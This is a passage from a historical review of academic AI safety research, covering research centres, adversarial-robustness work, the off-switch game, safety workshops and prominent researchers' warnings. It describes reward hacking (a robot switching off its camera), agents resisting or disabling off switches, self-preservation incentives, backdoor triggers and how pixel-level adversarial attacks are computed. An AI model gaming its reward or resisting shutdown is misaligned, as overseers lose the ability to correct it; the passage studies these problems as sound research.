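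The two accounts of the cause can be reconciled. If the institute needed constant exceptions to the rules and the faculty lacked the staff or the inclination to make them, both could describe the result as an administrative problem. The rules alone probably don't explain the closure, because the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventionally academic group working on similarly large questions, outlived Bostrom's institute under the same faculty. But the faculty's side is largely missing, and Chris Timpson, its chair from 2018, declined to comment.

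None of the recorded complaints was about AI safety as a subject. One academic from another department had the impression that the philosophers thought little of the institute, but that could have been because of its methods. The closure therefore isn't strong evidence that Oxford rejected the subject. It does show that a centre can do little with £13.3 million if its hosts won't let it hire.

### Cambridge and Berkeley up to 2026

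The Cambridge centre survived but has struggled to secure a permanent director. A million-dollar grant, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge*, allowed it to create a five-year post. The historian Matthew Connelly took the job in July 2023 but was leaving for Columbia University by late 2024. In *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk advertised for a one-year replacement and made any permanent post conditional on the success of a new master's degree in global risk. Twelve years after its founders announced it, the centre was still looking for a way to "secure longevity" within the university.

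The centre is now one of three in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. S.M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, became director in March 2025. The latest entry in the university's *Articles about 'S.M Amadae'*, from May 2026, is about an open course on nuclear weapons. This range of subjects is consistent with the founders' plan, but it means the centre's survival is weak evidence of how committed Cambridge is to AI safety in particular.

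Berkeley's centre has had steadier support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records a second five-year grant, of $11,955,246, to expand research and student training. Not counting other funders, that was about $2.4 million a year, more than twice the rate of the first grant but a third of the budget Russell had once thought possible.

The centre was still active after that five-year term ended. It invited about 250 researchers, practitioners and policymakers to its tenth annual workshop in June 2026 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2026). The call for posters covered safeguards for language models (the systems behind chatbots), interpretability and AI ethics, as well as older interests of Russell's, such as formally verifying that a system behaves as intended.

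### What the centres left behind

The Oxford institute's alumni are probably its most important legacy, but many of them left academia. Jan Leike worked there before helping to develop a method of training language models on people's judgements of which answer is better. Every major chatbot now depends on this method. He later led alignment research at OpenAI and then moved to Anthropic. The institute can't take credit for the method, but it employed him when very few places would have paid anyone to think about alignment. Ough finds that other former staff work at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies. Evans and two of the institute's junior researchers created a test that major developers still use to check whether language models give truthful answers.

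Some of the institute's papers lasted too. Armstrong co-wrote *Corrigibility*, the 2015 paper on agents that accept being switched off. Katja Grace, Evans and others surveyed AI researchers about when machines would match human abilities and how badly this might turn out, and Grace has since repeated the survey with larger samples. In 2018 the institute and its collaborators published a widely read report on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. Sandberg recalls that staff started publishing at AI conferences partly to answer practitioners who doubted there was any real science in AI safety. He is not a neutral judge of how much this achieved, but he concedes that on many topics people outside the institute did most of the work to build a field.

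It is harder to measure how far the centres made it acceptable for others to work on the subject. Sandberg remembers "sneers of derision" at many of the institute's early topics. By the end of 2016, a doctoral student interested in AI safety could point to a letter signed by the president of the AAAI, a competitive grant programme, and a Berkeley centre whose head had written a standard AI textbook. That must have made some conversations with supervisors easier. The nearly 300 applications in 2015 suggest that plenty of academics were willing to be associated with the topic, although some may have applied mainly because funding was available.

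Few of the centres were quick to publish AI safety research at the main machine-learning conferences, where it mattered most. Safety papers were still rare there in 2019, three years after the Berkeley centre opened.

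## What did academics study before language models?

In June 2016, two months before Berkeley announced its centre, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out a research agenda that any machine-learning department could work on. Four of its six authors worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, and the other two were Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Paul Christiano of Berkeley. The paper was about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour caused by poor design or careless training. It listed five problems and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

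| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way through |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its camera, because it earns points for seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers, because nobody has time to check every item |
| Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean |
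| Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Side effects and reward hacking happen when designers give the robot the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when the objective is right but people can't check often enough whether the robot is meeting it. Exploration and distributional shift can cause accidents even with a perfect objective, because the robot is still learning or has learned from unsuitable examples.

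Much of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated older worries about powerful AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had described the damage such an AI might do in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. Amodei and colleagues thought that people could discuss accidents without such extreme cases, which tended to produce imprecise speculation. In their example, a robot earns points only for moving a box across a room. It earns no points for avoiding a vase in its path, and its designers can't list every object it should leave alone. The designers have also chosen a bad goal, but a student can study this mistake by running the robot in a simulator and counting the vases it breaks.

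The obvious fixes have their own problems. If the robot loses points for any change to the room, it has a reason to stop people from moving things. Its designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't safe when the robot is holding a heavy box. They could also limit the robot's influence over its surroundings. But a standard measure of influence depends on how many outcomes an agent can choose between, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes scores no higher than a light switch.

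In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), DeepMind researchers turned several of these problems into small computer games played on a grid. Two standard learning agents became good at collecting the reward they were given, but failed the games in which that reward differed from what the designer wanted. They failed as expected, because neither had a way to detect the difference.

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, called *Concrete Problems* a "landmark paper". Of its five problems, safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizeable literatures in 2016, while side effects and reward hacking had much less. The work on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a numerical reward) that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed is mostly about keeping an agent within set limits in an uncertain environment, usually a simulated one. Control engineers had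 worked on similar questions for decades.

Under a broad definition, safety research covered even more topics. ETO's list of prominent, fast-growing topics includes fairness, explainable models, data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from) and detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Adversarial robustness

Researchers were already studying adversarial examples when *Concrete Problems* appeared. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make leading image classifiers mislabel a picture by altering it too little for people to notice.

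A simple linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose it multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight of 0.01, adds the results, subtracts 5, and labels the picture "cat" if the score is above zero. A picture of a dog scores −0.2. An attacker raises every input by 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change adds only 0.0003 to the score, but together they add 0.3, so the score becomes 0.1 and the label becomes "cat". If some weights were negative, the attacker would lower the inputs with those weights instead.

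If each input instead moved up or down by 0.03 at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by only about 0.01. The attack works because every change moves the score in the same direction. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the shift in the score as the size of the change times the average size of the weights times the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the shift would be 3 instead of 0.3.

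Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their attack calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then changes every pixel in that direction by the same small amount. The attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of images of handwritten digits. Training the network on both attacked and clean images cut this to 17.9%, though it was still very confident in its mistakes.

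The linear explanation of adversarial examples is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in a random direction, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The arithmetic still shows how changes too small to notice can add up to a large change in a network's output.

In 2017, a group at MIT gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed training a network to minimise its worst loss over all permitted changes to the input:

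minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where no element of δ is larger than ε

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the network's parameters. L is the loss, a number that is high when the network is confidently wrong. The attacker picks the change δ, which may alter each pixel by at most ε, to make the loss as high as possible. The designer picks θ to make that highest loss as low as possible, on average over the data. If the highest loss for an image is low enough, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

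Nobody can try every possible change, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst one. They started from a random point within the limit, took several small steps that each increased the loss, and pulled any pixel that had moved too far back inside the limit. They updated the network using the resulting images and repeated the process. To check the method, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images, and it nearly always ended at a similar loss. This suggests the attack comes close to the worst case such methods can find, but doesn't prove it.

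Mądry and colleagues tested their networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and trucks. On the digits, their network labelled 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, where each pixel could change by 8 steps out of 255 (about 0.03, as in the example above), it labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly but only 45.8% of attacked ones. The same kind of network without this training reached 95.2% on clean images, so the training reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs. Robustness also required larger networks. Very small ones, when trained against the strong attack, gave every digit the same label.

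Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images to about 74%, using 300 million synthetic training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) then reached 75.28% by filtering out small variations inside an already trained network. That is about 30 percentage points higher than in 2017, and against a tougher set of attacks. But the best ordinary classifiers get nearly all unattacked images right.

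Greater scale probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that current methods will level off at around 90% accuracy, even with unlimited data. They estimate that reaching that level would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 high-end chips. In a small test they ran, people also scored only about 90%. The attack had sometimes altered a picture so much that its original label no longer fitted, so part of the remaining error is a fault in the benchmark.

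### Reward learning and the off switch

Berkeley's new centre concentrated on reward learning. One of its first papers, *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), returned to the problem of switching an agent off. Soares and colleagues had at best made an agent indifferent to its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* changed the agent's goal instead. Its robot tries to maximise whatever a particular human values, but isn't certain what that is.

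The robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which is true.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
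|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human stops the action only when it is bad. Compared with acting at once, it avoids an average loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4. Compared with switching off, it keeps an average gain of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the smaller of the two, 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, this incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it useful information, so it needs no instinct for obedience.

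The proof assumes that the human knows whether the action is good and chooses accordingly. If the human makes the wrong call 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5 instead of 6. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above that the robot does better by ignoring the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch.

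The robot must also stay uncertain. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to a perfect human is worth 9.9. If the human errs just 1% of the time, deferring loses that advantage. The robot has less reason to defer as it learns more about what the human wants. Designers could make it less sure than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of available actions.

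Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged, is that the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide for itself. The game also covers only one decision, while a real system would make many.

Critics concentrated on what happens if the designers make a mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey argued that the robot's incentive to obey can disappear if programmers give it the wrong model of what people might value. For example, if the model leaves out the possibility that an action is harmful, the robot will treat an order to stop as human error. This is a serious weakness because an off switch is most needed when the designers have got something wrong. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on something easier to verify than the robot's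 whole set of beliefs, such as one small component.

Other researchers developed the theory further. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats the problem as a game in which chance first picks the value of the action and only the human learns the result. A related method, inverse reward design, treats the reward a designer writes down as an incomplete description of what the designer wants. This method prevents side effects to some degree, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. But the off-switch result was still about idealised agents. It gave a good reason to build machines that are uncertain about their goals, but did not explain how to give a real machine the right amount of uncertainty about something as complicated as human preferences.

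### Why robustness suited universities

Robustness was much easier to study in an ordinary computer science department. Mądry's network for handwritten digits had only three main layers before its output, and CIFAR-10 pictures measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a research group could train and attack a classifier without a company's computing budget. This became less true of the top-ranked models, and Bartoldson's best took more than 10²¹ calculations to train.

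Robustness also had a clear score. Once researchers had agreed on a data set and a limit on the changes, they could compare defences by a single percentage, and reviewers could judge a new method without settling philosophical questions. Mądry and colleagues released their code and challenged others to break their networks. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench has results for 98 CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024 under the same 8-step limit. Reward learning had nothing comparable, partly because it is hard to score whether a machine has understood what someone wants.

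By 2018, three studies by Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner and Anish Athalye had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported. The results embarrassed the field, but they gave researchers a steady supply of well-defined work, since each new defence could be attacked in another paper.

Researchers could justify work on robustness without mentioning extinction. Mądry and colleagues pointed to self-driving cars, face recognition and malware detection. They thanked the National Science Foundation (the main American funder of computer science research), Google and the Sloan Foundation for funding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also had a National Science Foundation grant, but their other funders included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, which were both explicitly worried about advanced AI. Two papers can't show how the whole field was funded,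 but robustness researchers clearly didn't need a funder concerned about superintelligence.

### Were tiny image changes a real threat?

Some researchers thought that the convenient rules had misdirected the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined the literature on defences and found well over fifty recent papers that used much the same rules, under which an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Most of these papers presented their work as a contribution to security, but Gilmer and colleagues considered them "abstract, toy games". They looked for a real product or system that an attacker would want to fool with changes nobody could see, and found no compelling case.

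The usual example of an attack was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. A safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down. Real attackers also use crude methods. People who illegally stream boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright filters, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers write their messages from scratch instead of making small changes to a random email.

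A defence against tiny changes could even make a system less secure. Many defences made classifiers worse on ordinary images, so an attacker who kept submitting normal pictures would find a mistake sooner. The protection also did not extend far beyond the changes the designers had in mind. Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's digit network, then the best available, by altering only the background and leaving the digit readable, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew random straight lines across the digits instead, they typically needed only six attempts to fool it.

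Ian Goodfellow, who had helped start this line of research, co-wrote the critique but disagreed with parts of it. He thought that how easily an attacker could find and repeat an error mattered more for security than how many errors there were. A model that rarely fails on ordinary images may still be a poor choice if an attacker can make it fail at will. He also defended work on small changes as basic research, as long as it revealed something fundamental about neural networks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a similar reason for studying the problem. Classifiers that beat people on ordinary images can do worse than the least informed person on attacked ones, which suggests that they make decisions in a fundamentally different way from people.

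The complaint about security has held up well. *Ares* (2022), a paper on tools for simulating attacks, reports that practitioners still found the usual threat model unconvincing. In a survey it cites, most organisations knew about adversarial examples but had no tools to deal with them, and one replied that the subject "looks futuristic". The case for basic research is stronger, but it depends partly on whether the lessons apply to other problems. Goodfellow and his co-authors had originally chosen small changes as a toy problem that was easy to score, hoping that a solution would also work elsewhere. By 2018, in a paper with Gilmer and others, Goodfellow agreed that the best solutions did little more than optimise the score and didn't seem to protect against other kinds of attack.

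## How did safety research enter the machine-learning conferences?

Robustness papers could reach the main tracks of the machine-learning conferences without special help. Concern about more advanced AI mostly entered through workshops, and the organisers of the first workshops presented it as a reliability problem.

### Reliability workshops, 2016 and 2017

On 23 June 2016, ICML hosted a workshop in New York called Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. ICML's *All workshops at a glance* lists it among twelve that day, including ones on music discovery and educational testing. The organisers were Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied the dangers of superintelligent AI.

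*CfP*, the call for papers (Steinhardt, 2016), asked how people could be confident that a system that had performed well in the past would keep doing so on new or hostile inputs. Its examples were self-driving cars and surgical assistants. One of its three themes was how people could monitor a large system and step in when it went wrong, which is close to the oversight problem in *Concrete Problems*. The call did not mention superintelligence or extinction, so a researcher who found such talk absurd could submit a paper without embarrassment.

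Five days later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop on safety and control for AI, the third of four AI workshops the office co-hosted that year (Spice, 2016, *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*). The 17 speakers came from universities, companies and government. They included Dietterich and Manuela Veloso, who had both won grants in the 2015 competition, and officials from the National Security Council and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems*, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute spoke at a smaller technical meeting the day before (Carnegie Mellon University, *Recorded Sessions*).

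Superintelligence came up, but more of the discussion was about ordinary engineering. A typical problem was how a self-driving car should hand control back to its driver at roadworks on a rainy night. The White House report that followed in October did recommend research on longer-term AI capabilities and how to manage the challenges they might bring. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) calls this result "very promising".

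The reliability workshop returned that December at NeurIPS, then called NIPS, with 29 papers. Steinhardt, Liang and Weller organised it with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, or CSER, co-sponsored it, described the papers as AI safety research, and hoped that such meetings would "embed safety in the wider field". The official NeurIPS programme, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, listed the aim as strengthening reliability engineering for machine learning. Both descriptions seem fair, since notes published by the Future of Life Institute confirm that the workshop covered both long-term and immediate problems. ICML hosted another edition in 2017.

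### What a workshop can and can't do for a subject

Safety workshops began to appear regularly in 2019. SafeAI met in Honolulu on 27 January at the AAAI's annual conference, and CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers. An IBM team won the best paper prize for a way to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave. The editors of CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) worked at three European universities, a French research institute and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They put a session on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, between sessions on autonomous systems and automated driving. A sister workshop, AISafety, met in Macao that August at IJCAI, the main international AI conference, as dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019) records.

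Meetings like these help a young subject. A student whose supervisor is sceptical can point to a respected keynote speaker, such as Francesca Rossi at SafeAI. The papers are easy to cite because CEUR-WS, a free publisher of workshop proceedings, keeps them online permanently. People with no colleagues in their department interested in the subject can meet future co-authors. A workshop also gains some prestige from its host conference, because the conference has to choose among proposals. NeurIPS (2022) said it regretted turning away many good ones that year.

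A conference approves only the proposal for a workshop, and the workshop's organisers then choose the papers. A call for papers for the IJCAI workshop, posted on the submissions site EasyChair, welcomed work that IJCAI had rejected and compared the proceedings to a preprint server. SafeAI accepted 28 of 48 submissions (58%) in 2023, 17 as full papers and 11 as posters, according to *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023). A main track accepts roughly a quarter. Because of this higher acceptance rate, and because most of the reviewers already care about safety, an accepted workshop paper does little to impress a hiring committee.

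Even a safety workshop could attract few papers about advanced AI. The organisers of Safe ML, held at ICLR in May 2019, wanted to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna, one of the organisers, counted 35 accepted papers and about 100 attendees in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019). Only five of the papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 were about adversarial examples. One of the five considered a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee, and could make the prediction easier by waking the owner early. The panellists saw a lot of overlap between near-term and long-term research, but there was also a concern that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough for long-term ones.

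In 2019, the main tracks of the three big conferences had nine safety papers between them, so five at one small workshop was still a lot.

### NeurIPS makes everyone write about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS required every submission to include a statement of its broader impact, covering ethical issues and consequences for society. Researchers submitting purely theoretical papers could reply that the question did not apply. Others described the benefits of their work and then the risks, often familiar ones such as bias, loss of privacy, lost jobs or energy use. Even a sincere statement could be written in half an hour at the end of a project, when nobody was going to change its design.

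In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that included a question about negative effects on society alongside others about reproducibility and the use of data.

The rule requiring statements applied to thousands of authors, but it doesn't seem to have drawn them into safety research. Safety's share of papers at the three main conferences was 0.7% in both 2020 and 2021. This is a demanding test, since a new project can take more than a year and the statements were meant to make people reflect on their existing work.

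### From workshops to full tracks

The organisers of the ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS in 2022, who included Steinhardt and Krakovna, dropped the earlier caution about discussing catastrophe. They believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for authors who adequately explained how their research related to existential risk, by engaging with existing arguments about the danger or with strategies for reducing it.

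AAAI had meanwhile given safety a more formal place by announcing a special track on Safe and Robust AI for its 2023 conference. It was circulating the call for papers in July 2022 (AAAI, 2022), four months before the release of ChatGPT. A special track has its own topic and chairs, but its papers go through the conference's regular submission procedure and appear in its proceedings, so they carry more weight than workshop papers. AAAI's *Call for Papers for the Special Track on Safe and Robust AI* warns of "catastrophic failures", but it treats safety largely as engineers use the term, and the listed topics are mostly about control, uncertainty and formal verification. One of the track's three chairs, Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon, had spoken at the White House workshop in 2016.

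The track became Safe, Robust and Responsible AI in 2024, and AAAI announced a track on AI alignment instead for the 2025 conference. The published contents lists include 66 papers in the first alignment track (AAAI, 2025) and 106 in the second (AAAI, 2026). One of the 2025 papers, co-written by Stuart Russell, extended the off-switch game to cases where the human and the robot can't see everything. Others had little to do with keeping AI under control, including a 2025 study of classroom questions written with AI help and a 2026 paper on a system for diagnosing melanoma. The totals therefore overstate how much alignment research AAAI published, at least under a narrow definition.

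Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, is one of the two chairs of the alignment track for the 2027 conference. He helped organise the NeurIPS reliability workshop in 2016 and spoke at Safe ML in 2019. In the new call, AAAI (2026) wants alignment problems to rank as fundamental research questions "on the same level as" work on capabilities. The track has its own review criteria, including a paper's relevance to alignment and its engagement with earlier work on the subject. Authors must choose between this track and the main one, because papers can't move between them. Those who choose the alignment track are more likely to get reviewers who know the literature, but they don't have to convince reviewers who are unfamiliar with it.

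Safety researchers have also set up their own conferences. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 and its second there a year later. Its name reflects an attempt to bring the safety and ethics communities together. A dedicated conference is a good place to do that, but it is poor evidence that the rest of computer science has accepted either subject, because people uninterested in them have no reason to attend.

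### Did the workshops lead or follow?

The early workshops came long before the growth in main-track safety papers. Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild first met in 2016, but in 2022 safety still made up only 1% of papers at the three main conferences. The sharp rise came between the 2023 and 2024 conferences. This delay suggests that workshops alone were not enough to bring safety into the main tracks.

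Several of the newer venues appeared after the rise had begun. In July 2024, ICML hosted workshops on the next generation of AI safety, on models of human feedback for alignment, and on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual computations inside a model. Papers for AAAI's first alignment track were due that August. Authors had already submitted their papers to that year's three main conferences, so neither the workshops nor the track can have caused the jump. The organisers were responding to an already popular subject, though their venues may have encouraged some later papers.

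AAAI's Safe and Robust AI track is harder to interpret. Its organisers planned it before ChatGPT and before the jump, but a narrow count of safety research would exclude much of the work they invited. The track is better evidence that interest in reliable systems was already growing than that concern about advanced AI had reached AAAI.

Not all of the older workshops shared in the boom. AISafety received only 11 submissions in 2024 and accepted eight (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)*). In the same year, the number of safety papers at the three main conferences nearly quadrupled. The workshop had already combined its 2023 programme with that of a workshop on safe reinforcement learning, because the organisers of both thought a joint programme would be more compelling. AISafety grew out of safety engineering, and its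 2024 keynotes were about aviation rules and a French programme on trustworthy AI. Researchers with a new way to break a chatbot's safeguards could probably find a more suitable audience elsewhere, including in a conference's main track.

The early workshops may still have mattered by keeping a small community together. When chatbots attracted many more researchers to safety, people such as Steinhardt and Hadfield-Menell already had professorships and years of experience, and could supervise students and review papers. Nobody can measure how much difference this made, because nobody can observe the same boom without the workshops. But since most of the new papers came from outside the specialist safety organisations, the workshops probably affected the field that newcomers joined more than when they joined it.

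### Recursive self-improvement at ICLR

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion", and for decades mainly philosophers, futurists and a few unconventional computer scientists discussed the idea. In April 2026, ICLR hosted a workshop on it in Rio de Janeiro. ICLR's official description presents self-improvement as "moving from thought experiments to deployed AI systems", and gives examples such as language-model agents that rewrite their own code. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) mistakenly places the workshop at ICML.

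The workshop accepted 110 papers, five times as many as SafeAI had in 2019. Its organisers included Jürgen Schmidhuber, who had worked on self-improving programs for decades, and employees of ByteDance and of the two sponsors, Tencent and Meta. One of the workshop's six themes covered alignment, security and safety. Most of the titles in ICLR's *Accepted Papers* are about improving coding agents, robots and reasoning models, and only a handful, such as "Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents", concern safety.

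The workshop was part of a larger body of research. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, on topics ranging from models that revise their own answers to AI systems that conduct AI research. Much of this work is far from an intelligence explosion, and a researcher can improve how a model checks its own code without believing in one.

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people at AI companies, universities and elsewhere, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers had invited 182 people and found many of the participants through papers and workshops on related topics or through personal contacts, so the proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company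 researchers were.

AAAI's alignment track for 2027 also lists recursive self-improvement as a topic. The call invites papers on how people can oversee AI systems that do research, including safety research, and how to recognise when that oversight is failing.

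## Why did prominent professors begin to warn of catastrophe?

Most people who write safety papers have never spoken publicly about human extinction. The few professors who have include some of the most honoured people in computer science and mathematics, so governments and newspapers gave them attention that conference papers never get. Their reasons differed. Stuart Russell worried about how AI researchers define success, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio about how quickly language models were improving, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman about the lack of any theory of how such systems behave.

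### Russell and the wrongly stated goal

Russell's textbook describes an AI system as an agent that chooses whatever actions best achieve its objective. In *Of Myths and Moonshine* (2014), an essay for the website Edge, he argued that such agents become dangerous as they become more capable, whether or not they are conscious or malicious. People can't state exactly what they value, so the objective will always be at least slightly wrong. Any sufficiently capable system will also try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help with almost any task.

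A slightly wrong objective causes trouble when a system optimises it. Suppose people care about ten features of an outcome but the objective includes only six. A system that maximises the objective will often push the other four to extremes, because the smallest gain on the six outweighs any loss on the rest. If a port's scheduling system is scored only on ships unloaded per day, exhausting the crane drivers doesn't lower its score until they stop work. A more capable system makes the problem worse because it finds extreme solutions that a weaker one would miss.

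A machine built to complete a task has a reason to resist any correction that would stop it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to disable its off switch because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". His remedy was to keep the machine uncertain about what people want, an idea he and his Berkeley colleagues had already formalised in the off-switch game.

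The warnings did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Russell asked his readers to imagine an email from a superior alien civilisation announcing its arrival in thirty to fifty years. He thought humanity would not send back an out-of-office reply, but that it was responding to AI in roughly that way.

In 2014 the argument was deduced from a definition, and no existing machine could have resisted anyone. It applies most clearly to a machine with one fixed objective, which a language model trained to predict text doesn't obviously have. The argument applied better once companies began to train language models by trial and error to complete tasks, because that training rewards them for reaching a goal.

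### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Hinton of the University of Toronto and Bengio of the Université de Montréal shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning.

Hinton had been gloomy about AI for years, though few people noticed. *The Doomsday Invention* (2015), Raffi Khatchadourian's New Yorker profile of Bostrom, describes Hinton and Bostrom talking at a meeting in London. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". When Bostrom asked why he went on with the research, Hinton replied that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Khatchadourian then asked whether people could control an AI, and Hinton answered that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with babies and their mothers as the exception.

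Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason he changed his mind was that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long regarded as a milestone.

Hinton's other reason came from his research on computers that would save power by working more like brains. It convinced him that ordinary digital computers have an advantage over brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each study different material, then pool what they have learned by averaging the changes to what may be a trillion connections. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which he estimates carry about a hundred bits each.

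That comparison is sound as engineering, and companies do train large models on many machines at once in much this way. But it only concerns how fast machines can learn. Hinton's belief that people may fail to control the result still depends on the analogy he gave Khatchadourian. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. He has said his own instinct is above 50%, but he lowers it because colleagues he respects are less worried.

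Since leaving Google, Hinton has mainly given lectures and interviews. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and used his banquet speech that December to warn that nobody knows whether people can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves. In 2025 he suggested that developers try to give AI something like a mother's concern for her baby, though he has not said how.

Bengio's views changed more, because he had been less worried to begin with. He had signed the 2015 open letter and read Russell's book, but he thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. ChatGPT changed his mind over the winter of 2022–23. By July 2023, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Russell, he thought it could arrive within two decades and possibly within a few years. He has since said that he had avoided the problem partly because he wanted to feel good about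 his work, and that thinking about his children and grandson made him face it.

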